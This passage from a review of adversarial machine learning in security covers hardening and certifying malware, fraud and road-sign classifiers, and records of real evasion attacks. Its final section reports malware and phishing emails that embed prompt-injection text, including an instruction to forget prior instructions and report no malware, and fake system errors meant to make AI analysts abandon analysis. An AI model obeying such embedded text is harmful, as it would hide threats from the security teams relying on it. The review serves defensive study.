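| PGD | 90.60% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without rules | 90.71% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with rules | 90.60% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 91.20% | 95.24% |

Using 6,000 easily generated examples instead of 1,500 made no visible difference. Adding the rules didn't help either, because a list of features can satisfy every written rule and still look nothing like the programs a real attack produces.

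### Direction and size

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how each attack moves a malware example through feature space. They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks move the example in the same direction and 0 when they move it at right angles to each other. They measure the size of a move as the distance moved divided by the distance from the original malware to the nearest harmless example that the model classifies correctly.

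For botnet traffic, the changes made by PGD and FENCE had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, and both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. For malware, the changes made by PGD and AIMED had a similarity of only 0.39. Their average size was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for AIMED, so training on PGD examples covered only changes that were far smaller than AIMED's and mostly in other directions.

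AIMED's average of 42.26 may be misleading. The paper lists a standard deviation of 0 beside it and 629 beside MoEvA2's average of 0.02, which suggests that the two standard deviations were swapped. If so, a few extreme examples may account for much of AIMED's average.

The size of a perturbation may also matter less than its direction. On two of the three botnets, FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD did, yet training on PGD examples still gave full protection against FENCE.

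Even a match in both direction and size may not be enough. In the team's third test, on text classification, misspellings and synonyms moved examples in similar directions and by similar amounts. A model for detecting offensive tweets classified 18% of tweets correctly after a synonym attack. Training on misspellings raised this to 28%, and training on synonyms from a different attack raised it to 45%. The misspelled examples were more tightly clustered, so they probably didn't cover many of the kinds of examples the model was weak on.

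Three applications are too few to establish a general rule, but they support trying a small batch of easy-to-generate examples before generating realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if a small batch doesn't help, a larger one won't either, although they tested only up to four times the original number of examples.

### Gains that depend on the test

The choice of test attack can also make hardening look better than it is. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on Lending Club loans and tested each against several attacks. The attacker could change the applicant's income, debt-to-income ratio, credit-card balance and share of the credit limit in use. A lender would normally get the last two from a credit bureau, so an applicant might have to pay off debt to change them.

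The table shows the ROC AUC of a transformer, a type of neural network, on a scale from 0 to 1. Altered loans made up a fifth of each hardened model's training data. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses a decision. The noise sets randomly chosen fields to their minimum or maximum, and can swap the loan's purpose or the applicant's postcode.

| Training data | Unaltered | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
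|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With all attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Gains were largest when the training and test attacks matched. Training with PGD greatly improved the score under PGD but had no effect on the score under noise. The same pattern appeared in data from a second lender, Prosper.

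The PGD result is unrealistically good, because the hardened model scored 0.976 on manipulated applications and only 0.902 on honest ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts fields by a fixed amount, which the model partly learns to recognise. PGD also appears to have altered only bad loans, since the model approved 84.9% of good loans with or without the attack. Any sign of manipulation therefore identified a borrower who would default. A real lender couldn't rely on this, because some people who exaggerate their income repay their loans.

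There is another problem with the results for the logistic regression, the simplest of the three models. It gives each field a fixed weight, so an attack built against the hardened regression would make every altered bad loan look safer, and the ROC AUC could only fall. Under PGD the ROC AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.948, so the test attack was probably built against a different model, such as the undefended one. A borrower attacking the hardened model wouldn't make changes that increased his chance of being refused.

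Training with all the attacks gave the most balanced results, and Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it when the attacker's method is unknown. It is a sensible default, but the test included only kinds of attack the model had trained on. A fairer test would include one left out of training.

### Why a hardened model must face an adaptive attack

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated nine recently published defences for image classifiers. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes harmful input changes harder to find but leaves the model vulnerable to them. New adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

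Each attack was adapted to the defence it targeted. Some defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so the attack used a change that worked on average across many random versions. Other defences included a step with no useful gradient, which the attack replaced with a smooth approximation. The two defences that did not rely on gradient masking used adversarial training, which helps explain why it became the standard method.

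Malware detectors need different adaptations because many of their features are binary, such as whether an app requests a permission. If a gradient attack changes a feature from 0 to 0.4, rounding can return it to 0, as with the card brands in FraudBench. The detector then appears to have resisted the attack, even though rounding removed the change.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found that a better rounding method raised the success rate of one existing attack on an undefended neural network from 49% to 100%. Against PAD-SMA, a defence that combines a hardened detector with a second model for detecting adversarial examples, the attack's success rate rose from 8% to 37%.

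They also designed an attack specifically for binary features. In earlier tests on PAD-SMA, none of 15 attacks had succeeded more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack succeeded 36% of the time with fewer than ten changed features, 90% with up to 50 and 95% with no limit. Two other adversarially trained detectors failed 97% and 99% of the time with no limit. Four defences that added a second detector without adversarial training did worse, failing more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes.

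These attacks had full access to the models and changed features instead of apps, so the rates don't apply directly to malware in circulation. The results for unlimited changes are less relevant than those for a small number, because an attacker may not be able to make hundreds of changes without breaking the app. But the earlier tests clearly overestimated PAD-SMA's robustness, and results from fifteen attacks are weak evidence of robustness if all the attacks handle binary features badly.

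### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a new attacker each time they hardened a detector. The attacker, a program also called REPLICANT, learns by trial and error how to disguise Android malware. At each step it can insert a fragment of code from a legitimate app or submit the malware to the detector. It only adds code, so the malware should keep its behaviour, although the team calculated how the features would change without building and running every altered app.

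In the black-box test, REPLICANT was trained against a substitute detector and then attacked a target that returned only "malicious" or "harmless". The team tested 1,764 combinations of substitute and target, using seven detectors and three sets of features. REPLICANT got 78.8% of the malware past the target within 20 submissions on average. The success rate was 96.6% when the substitute and target shared a design and a set of features.

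A version that chose at random which fragments to insert and when to submit the app succeeded 59.4% of the time. Most of the success therefore came from inserting legitimate code and trying again. Learning which code to insert added about 19 percentage points.

To harden the detectors, McFadden and colleagues repeated the following procedure 15 times:

1. Train a new REPLICANT attacker with full access to the current detector's scores.
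2. Collect every successful disguise found during the attacker's training.
3. Add these examples to the detector's training data and retrain it.

They then attacked the hardened detectors with REPLICANT and with APG, an older method that had supplied none of the training examples. Both attacks had full access to the detectors. The table shows F1 scores for the first month of new apps.

| Detector | F1 before | F1 after | REPLICANT's success after | APG's success after |
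|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 81.7 | 73.7 | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| SecSVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 7.2% | 17.2% |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 18.2% | 51.2% |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| Average | 80.4 | 74.8 | 9.9% | 16.3% |

The averages of 9.9% and 16.3% aren't directly comparable with the earlier 78.8%, because these attackers had full access and the earlier one didn't. In another of the team's tests, a full-access REPLICANT attacker succeeded 99.9% of the time against the undefended detectors, so the improvement is larger than the drop from 78.8%.

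Results for individual models also varied widely around the averages. APG still succeeded against HCC more than half the time, and SecSVM lost almost 18 points of F1 on ordinary apps. The random forest lost only 1.5 points and resisted both attacks best.

Training on APG's examples worked less well, as APG's attacks then succeeded 35.6% of the time and REPLICANT's 62.4%. APG tends to choose the same few fragments, while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns, so REPLICANT's examples cover more of what an attacker could do.

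Even this variety didn't protect the detectors against new code. In a separate experiment, the team hardened them using only half of the fragments. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, but 91.3% of the time with the full set. The detectors had evidently learned to ignore particular fragments rather than learning that legitimate code can accompany malware. Real attackers can find new fragments in any app they download, so this is the most serious limit on the result.

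### Updating a model without undoing the repair

Detectors also need updates because ordinary software and malware change over time. This change, called drift, lowers a model's performance even if nobody attacks it. McFadden and colleagues followed the detectors for up to three years. In one version, they updated each detector every month with the 400 new apps it was least certain about.

| Treatment | F1 over time | Attack success, full access | Attack success, black-box |
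|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardening, then updates with new adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly updates greatly improved F1, but they also let attacks on a hardened detector succeed about one time in five. The new apps included no REPLICANT disguises, so the updates did not reinforce the detector's resistance to them. The proposed remedy is to run one round of the hardening procedure on each month's new malware and add the resulting examples to the update. This kept nearly all the benefit of both updating and hardening.

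However, the attackers in this comparison were trained once and not updated. Such an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time against the hardened detectors, while one trained against those detectors in the earlier test succeeded 9.9% of the time. The 0.6% success rate against the remedy would probably also rise with a newly trained attacker.

The results also qualify elShehaby and Matrawy's finding that daily retraining alone blocked much of an attack on intrusion detectors. Their attacker used outdated gradients and couldn't check whether its changes worked. REPLICANT could try another change after each failure, and ordinary updates hardly affected it.

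Retraining can also do harm if the new examples are mislabelled. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) created about 78,000 altered Windows malware files that developers could use for hardening. When they retrained a classifier on data in which 0.5% of the files were altered malware with the wrong label, the share of altered malware that evaded the classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

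A company could cause this by accident if it used its current detector to label new files, because malware that evades the detector would be labelled harmless in the training data. The files also need checking, because one of the programs that Košťál and Jureček used sometimes returned a file unchanged or produced the same output for different inputs. They removed these files but did not check that the rest still worked as malware.

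### A procedure for hardening

Together, these experiments support the following procedure:

1. Before training, decide what the attacker can change and how much performance on ordinary data the model may lose. For a detector, the limit should apply to recall at a false-alarm rate that analysts can tolerate.
2. Make a small batch of realistic examples and a small batch of cheap ones. Use the cheap ones on a larger scale only if they improve results against the realistic attack.
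3. Check that the altered files or records are valid, are not duplicates and have labels from a source other than the model being hardened.
4. Keep at least one type of attack out of training, along with some of the changes available to the attacker, such as a share of the code fragments.
5. Train on a mixture of ordinary and altered examples from several attacks.
6. Test the model on ordinary data, with the attacks used in training, with those left out and with a new attack built against the hardened model. If it does better on altered data than on ordinary data, find out whether it has learned to recognise traces of the attack.
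7. Add new adversarial examples at every routine update, and repeat the tests with a newly trained attacker.

These tests could guide a choice among the seven Android detectors. If a loss of more than two F1 points were unacceptable, the linear SVM, SecSVM and DRMD would fail. HCC would pass, but APG, an attack not used in its training, evades it 51.2% of the time. The random forest would be the best candidate because it loses 1.5 points and neither attack succeeds more than 3.7% of the time. It would still need to be tested with code fragments left out of its training, the test in which REPLICANT's average success rate rose to 91.3%.

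## What can be proved about a model's resistance

The Android malware defence PAD-SMA largely held up against 15 attacks but not against a later one. Testing can only show that the attacks tried did not work, whereas a mathematical proof can show that no attack of a certain kind will work, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Researchers call such a proof a certificate.

A certificate for a model f at an input x guarantees that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in a stated set of altered versions of x. The set might contain every file that differs from a program by at most 128 bytes. Huang, Marchant and colleagues calculate in *RS-Del* (2023) that for a 10-kilobyte program this set has more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files, too many to test one by one.

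A certificate guarantees that the model's output stays the same, but that output may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate. No attack within the stated set can push accuracy below this figure. Accuracy measured in an attack test is only an upper limit, because a better attack might push it lower.

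### Monotone detectors

Adding features to a program can raise a monotone detector's score but never lower it. Suppose a detector gives an app 4 points for sending text messages, 2 for hiding its icon and −3 for containing a popular advertising library, which is more common in harmless apps. It blocks any app with at least 4 points. A monotone version can't use negative points, so the library counts for 0.

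| App | Ordinary detector | Monotone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that sends texts and hides its icon | 6, blocked | 6, blocked |
| The same malware with the library added | 3, allowed | 6, blocked |
| Honest app that sends texts and contains the library | 1, allowed | 4, blocked |

Padding no longer helps the attacker, but the detector now blocks an honest app because it can't count the library in the app's favour.

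Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced this drawback with a detector called MalSets. It turns each feature of an Android app, such as a permission or a web address, into 200 numbers and keeps the highest value in each position across all the app's features. It then adds these maximums into a score, using weights that can't be negative. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but can't lower one, so it can't lower the score.

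The team trained MalSets on apps from 2021, updated it every month and tested it on 30 months of later apps. Five attacks inserted up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps into malware that MalSets had detected, and none of the altered malware escaped detection. Without the restriction on the final weights, the strongest attack succeeded 96.5% of the time. The table shows how much the restriction lowered F1 on unaltered apps.

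| Design | Ordinary | Monotone |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Drebin (linear model) | 30.5 | 23.6 |

MalSets does better than the other monotone detectors partly because it uses every feature of an app, while the others use a fixed list of 10,000 features. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one, a monotone detector can't block the malware without also blocking the harmless app. This problem affected 32% of malware with the fixed list but only 3% with all features.

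Whether the restriction is worth losing ten points of F1 depends on how many attackers pad their malware. When the team disguised every malicious app and let the disguised apps into the monthly updates, the unrestricted version's F1 fell from 48.1 to 36.7. It fell to 30.3 when the attacker also kept analysts from being given those apps to label. MalSets stayed at 38.4 in both cases.

The proof also requires features that an attacker can only increase. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, tested monotone boosted trees on EMBER, a standard set of features for Windows programs. EMBER includes the proportion of each byte value, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes. The monotone trees resisted all eight attacks on 73.5% of files, compared with 75.0% for ordinary trees.

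The team then chose 40 features whose values are hard to lower, such as the number of sections in a program. No attack got past the monotone trees, and ordinary trees using the same features resisted the attacks on 99.0% of files. However, the monotone trees had a ROC AUC of only 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for the ordinary trees. Each attack had only 60 seconds per file. Longer attacks might succeed more often against the ordinary trees, but the proof for the monotone trees holds regardless of the time allowed.

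Better features could reduce this drawback. An attacker who replaces one system function with an equivalent one lowers the count of the first function but not the combined count of both. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any robust detector can be written as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features, though finding the transformation may be difficult.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Huang and colleagues' version for malware deletes each byte of each copy with probability p.

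Suppose an attacker changes r bytes of a file. With probability pʳ, the method happens to delete all the changed bytes from a copy, which then looks exactly like a copy of the original file. The attacker can therefore affect at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. If a share μ of the votes was for "malicious" before the attack, the share afterwards is at least:

μ − (1 − pʳ)

The file stays blocked if more than half of the votes are still for blocking it. With p = 0.995 and r = 128 changed bytes, pʳ is about 0.526, so the attacker can change at most 47.4% of the votes. A file that was blocked unanimously would keep at least 52.6% and stay blocked. For such a file, the guarantee holds for up to 138 changed bytes. A longer proof gives the same limit for attackers who also insert or delete bytes.

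Checking every possible copy would take too long, so the method samples on the order of 1,000 and estimates μ cautiously. The certificate therefore holds with high probability, but not with certainty.

Huang and colleagues applied this to MalConv, the neural network that reads raw bytes. Without smoothing, its accuracy was 98.9%.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median number of changed bytes covered |
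|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

A model that classified programs from only one byte in 200 had a certified accuracy of 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes. On a second dataset, however, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

A change of 137 bytes, about 0.06% of a typical file's size, is enough to defeat many simple detection rules, but four of six published attacks made changes well beyond what the certificates cover. A related method classifies separate chunks of a file, and its certified accuracy falls to zero when an attacker inserts as much content as the original file contained, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024). A monotone detector has no such size limit.

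Newer work tries to make smoothing more flexible or reduce the computation it needs. *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary between inputs, though it focuses mainly on text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers "proxy" certificates that take less computation, including one for insertions based on Huang and colleagues' method.

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) smoothed a detector that uses EMBER features. The smoothed detector needs only 50 runs per file and scored 99.81% on unaltered files. But its guarantee is doubtful, because the formula comes from a proof for random noise added to every feature, while this method sets some groups of features to zero and adds noise to only a few of the others. They also report no certified accuracy.

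### Masks against stickers

Masking methods protect image classifiers against a sticker of limited size. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) covers parts of a picture in turn with blank squares. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 overlapping squares to apply this method to German road signs. Any square sticker covering up to 2.4% of the picture fits completely under at least one of the squares.

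To certify a picture of a clean sign, the tester places each square on it alone, then every pair of squares, 666 combinations in total. The classifier must be right every time. If someone then adds a sticker to the sign, at least one square, M, hides the sticker completely. With M in place, alone or with a second square, the picture looks the same as it did in the clean test, so the classifier is still right.

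The defence doesn't know which square is M, so it works as follows:

1. It classifies the picture with each square alone. If all 36 answers agree, they match M's answer and are correct.
2. If they disagree, it takes each square whose answer differs from the majority and adds every other square in turn. It accepts the answer only if it never changes. A wrong answer fails this check because adding M corrects it.
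3. If no answer passes, it returns the majority answer. This must be correct, because otherwise M would have been in the minority and passed.

An ordinary classifier performed poorly on hidden digits, so Saxena and colleagues trained a second one on pictures covered by pairs of squares. The table shows the results with the defence in place.

| Training | Accuracy on clean signs | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under a sticker attack |
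|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| On covered pictures | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The attack targeted the classifier without its defence, so an adaptive attack could push accuracy below 85.7%, but not below the certified 60.0% on these pictures with a sticker of the stated size. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives a similar certified accuracy for PatchCleanser, 62.1%, for stickers covering 2% of the picture on ImageNet, a general collection of pictures in 1,000 classes.

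The defence must run the classifier 36 to 666 times per picture. At 30 pictures a second, that is roughly 1,000 to 20,000 runs a second for a single sign.

When a car photographs a sign that already has a sticker on it, it has no clean picture to certify. The defence may still return the right answer, but the car cannot check whether the guarantee applies to this sign. *MRCert* (2026) describes its method as the first masking defence to certify recovery of the correct answer from pictures that already carry a patch.

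### Verifying decision trees

Fraud and credit models often consist of many decision trees, whose scores change only when an input value crosses a threshold. A verifier can therefore group all possible inputs into a finite number of cases and look for the worst one.

Suppose a fraud model adds the scores of two decision trees and blocks a payment at 4 points or more. The first tree gives 3 points to payments above $450 and 1 point to the rest. The second gives 3 points to payments of up to $500 and 1 point to larger ones. A fraudster wants to pay $480 but would accept any amount from $380 to $580.

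A quick check adds the lowest score from each tree, 1 + 1 = 2, and can't rule out a successful attack. But no payment can be both below $450 and above $500. An exact check considers only possible amounts and finds a minimum score of 4, so the model blocks every payment in the range.

The lender or bank can set a different limit for each field, including zero for fields an attacker can't change. A limit on total cost could, for example, cover every combination of changes a fraudster could make for less than $50. The proof depends on these cost estimates, so it doesn't protect a bank that overestimates how hard a field is to change. The allowed cases must also satisfy feasibility constraints.

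*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times of 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. The time grew exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests, but the models that were fastest to verify were also less robust. Verification speed matters less for a bank than for a car, because a bank can verify a model before release.

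### What certificates leave out

An attacker may be able to make changes outside the set that a proof covers. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues designed LSE-Forest, a model whose robustness to small numerical changes is easier to verify. In tests by Herzog and colleagues, an attacker who inserted code evaded it every time.

Similarly, the sign certificates assume one small square sticker. They don't cover Ji and colleagues' ring around the edge of a sign, Zimmer and colleagues' scattered infrared patterns, or Ma and colleagues' invented signs.

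A certificate may cover the right kind of change but not a large enough one. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies resistance only to changes in features that an intruder controls directly. Its guarantees extend to a total distance of 0.05 or 0.15, but an attacker who changes each of those features by 0.05 can move a flow a total of 0.19 to 0.26.

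A certificate also covers only one component. A proof about Gmail's PDF scanner wouldn't help if an attacker could route the file to another scanner. A certified sign classifier can't protect a car whose detector fails to find the sign.

A proof also does not prevent drift. If a detector misses a new kind of malware, the certificate may guarantee only that it will keep missing it. In the data used to test MalSets, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had not appeared in the training year. Updates can improve detection, and MalSets remains monotone after each one because its design requires this. Certificates that depend on a model's particular votes or thresholds have to be recalculated after an update.

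Certificates can also mislead their users. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out that an altered input can have a certificate too. Malware already changed enough to pass as harmless may come with a guarantee that a few more changes won't affect the verdict. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) warns that users may expect more from "guaranteed" robustness than the mathematics provides, and that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification methods.

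The software that issues certificates can also contain errors. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that attackers could exploit flaws in earlier certifiers. They built a certifier and proved that its code was correct.

### What a narrow proof is worth

Despite these limits, a narrow proof can rule out attacks that testing can't. McFadden and colleagues' hardened Android detectors resisted code fragments used in training but not new ones. Testers could never try every fragment in every app, but a monotone detector resists all of them, provided that inserting code only adds features. Testers can then concentrate on attacks that remove or disguise malicious features, a problem Herzog and colleagues leave open.

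Failed proofs can also guide testing and hardening. Saxena and colleagues' best model has no certificate for 40% of the sign pictures, so testers can try stickers on those first. When an exact check of a decision-tree model fails, it produces an altered loan application that changes the model's decision. The lender can check whether a real borrower could submit it and, if so, use it to harden the model.

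## Records of real attacks and failures

Researchers choose the attacks in laboratory tests and proofs, whereas records of real incidents can show which attacks criminals use and which failures happen without an attacker. But these records include only incidents that someone noticed, traced to a cause and published.

### Do attackers use the methods researchers test?

Many laboratory attacks use the model's gradient. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, from two universities and three companies, argue that criminals have little reason to do the same. A criminal wants a result, such as a stolen password, and will take the easiest route to it. If a blurred logo gets a fake login page past a detector, the criminal has no need to calculate the ideal change to every pixel.

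A model can also be hard for attackers to reach. Spammers on Facebook have to get past four layers of checks, which look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, abnormal behaviour and, finally, forbidden content. Those who fail usually can't tell which layer stopped them, so they learn little about how to fool the content model.

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

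Researchers examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector, which checks whether a web page looks like the site of a well-known brand and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it passed on 9,174 pages out of hundreds of thousands. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, which took about 4,600 screenshots. The other 4,500 were unlike the training data, for instance because a brand had a new logo, so drift caused far more of the detector's uncertainty than evasion did.

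The table shows what the phishers had done to the 100 pages. Some pages combined several tactics.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

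Phishers have used tricks such as blurring and cropping for decades to stop software from reading text in images, and none of these tricks requires computing a model's gradients.

However, the sample has a serious gap because it contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. A successful attack would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also selected pages by eye, so they could have missed gradient attacks, whose changes can be too faint to see. They accept that only the attacker could confirm how a page was made. In a 2023 presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

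The logs are good evidence that simple tricks cause trouble for a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses anything more advanced.

### Eight supposed real-world cases

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examines eight cases that other publications presented as real or practical attacks. Most came from ATLAS, a public catalogue run by MITRE, an American non-profit.

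Three of the eight were academic experiments, in which researchers copied a translation model, used a printed patch on a hat to avoid face recognition, and played a sound that fooled a voice-identification system. Three were weaknesses that outsiders found and made public: the Cylance antivirus bypass, a way around Proofpoint's spam filter, and a face-recognition company's unprotected code and training data. In the seventh, Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results, which required no machine learning on either side.

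Only the eighth case clearly involved criminals defeating a model for money. A government tax office in China used face recognition to validate invoices. Fraudsters stole photographs of other people, animated them with deepfake software to pass the check, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues propose changing the process by requiring people to register in person and giving them a cryptographic key. With a better face-recognition model, the office would still have relied on something that criminals can copy.

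Raff and colleagues left out cases that people had carried out by hand, which excludes many of the simple attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues consider most common. The count of one real crime among eight cases is therefore not an estimate of how often such attacks occur.

The review's main argument is that hardening costs most companies more than it saves. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, attacks make up a share p of its inputs, and hardening lowers its accuracy by z. If every error costs the same and training is free, hardening breaks even when

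z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points. This assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the hardened model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. Several of the hardened models in the retraining experiments lost more than 0.95 points on ordinary data.

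The result changes considerably if attacks are expensive. When a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same assumptions give

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

If k is 10, the company can accept a loss of up to 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, since a bank can often recover money from an ordinary borrower but not from a criminal who has moved it abroad. They recommend robust models for banks, governments, and suppliers whose models other companies build into their products. They also consider hardening one of the few good defenses against the Cylance bypass, because any customer could study the product at home.

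To use either formula, a company needs to know p, which incident databases can't provide. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the model's decisions. If auditors examine 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, p is probably below 0.1%. The same calculation gives the number of crash-free miles needed to demonstrate a low death rate. But the check works only if the auditors can recognise an attack.

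### What a lack of reports can prove

One objection to both papers is that victims often can't tell how an attacker got in. A fooled detector logs the malicious file as harmless. A company that later discovers the intrusion may know only that the detector missed the file, and it has little reason to tell the public.

If ten gradient attacks took place and each had a 5% chance of being publicly reported, the chance of no reports would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 200 attacks, it would be less than 0.01%. A lack of reports is therefore compatible with rare use of these methods, but it is evidence against widespread use unless victims almost never identify or disclose the attacks.

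elShehaby and Matrawy repeated in May 2026 that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. Four more years of experience make the claim somewhat stronger, although intrusion victims still have the same difficulty in identifying the method.

Gradient tests can be useful even if criminals never calculate a gradient. Nasr and colleagues, whose test exposed a weakness in Gmail's file router, point out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones. The gradient helps testers find the weakness faster. It matters more whether an attacker could make the same changes. McFadden and colleagues randomly inserted code into Android malware, which worked more often than not. Their method is close to the guesswork that Apruzzese and colleagues describe.

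### Malware that addresses an AI analyst

Security companies now use large language models to read suspicious programs and explain what they do. Malware authors can attack these models by putting text in a program that they hope the model will treat as an instruction, a technique researchers call prompt injection.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt to trick AI models into missing malware. In June 2025, someone anonymously uploaded a program to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal. It contained a message telling any AI model that read it to forget its instructions and report no malware. Check Point tested the program on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message and continued their analysis.

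The program looked unfinished. It set up resources that it never used and printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Hendrik de Bruin, a Check Point consultant, told The Stack that the program was "definitely not at a nation-state level of sophistication".

A year later, a more capable group tried the same idea. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers, and attributes it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 false system messages about problems such as full disks, expired sessions and lack of memory. They appear intended to convince an AI system analysing the program that its tools are failing, so that it stops the analysis. SentinelLABS also lists two other malicious programs from recent attacks that carried text aimed at AI analysis,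 one intended to stop Anthropic's Claude Code.

SentinelLABS examined the program's code but doesn't report testing the messages on an AI analyst, so it is unknown whether they work. A month after the program was uploaded to VirusTotal, none of the conventional scanners there had flagged it. Those scanners don't read instructions, so the false messages can't be the reason it went undetected.

The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry on the same program, *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (OECD, 2026). According to its AI-generated summary, the messages cause AI tools to misinterpret or abandon their analysis, but SentinelLABS established only that someone had designed them to do so. A researcher who used the database to count successful attacks would include this one without any evidence that it had succeeded.

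Phishers have also used prompt injection. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) of Sublime Security, which sells email protection, report a real campaign to steal login details whose emails contained text aimed at AI detectors. They say that nearly all the prompt injection they see in real attacks is meant to make a security tool return a harmless verdict. This doesn't show what share of phishing emails use prompt injection or how often it works.

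### Have AI agents made evasion cheaper?

AI agents that can write and test software might reduce the work of evading a detector, but there is very little evidence on whether they have. In the incidents from 2025 and 2026, attackers targeted AI tools, which doesn't show whether attackers also use such tools to save work. SentinelLABS did find one script in the North Korean program that looked as if a language model had written it. The script only installed a programming language on the victim's computer, and nobody knows how much time a model might have saved the attackers.

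Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, rather than calculating an adversarial example. Building such a tool is software engineering, so agents might plausibly make it cheaper.

A 2021 competition described by Apruzzese and colleagues gives some idea of how much effort it used to take to evade phishing detectors. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector.

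| Final place | Queries to the detectors | Known effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Mostly automated |

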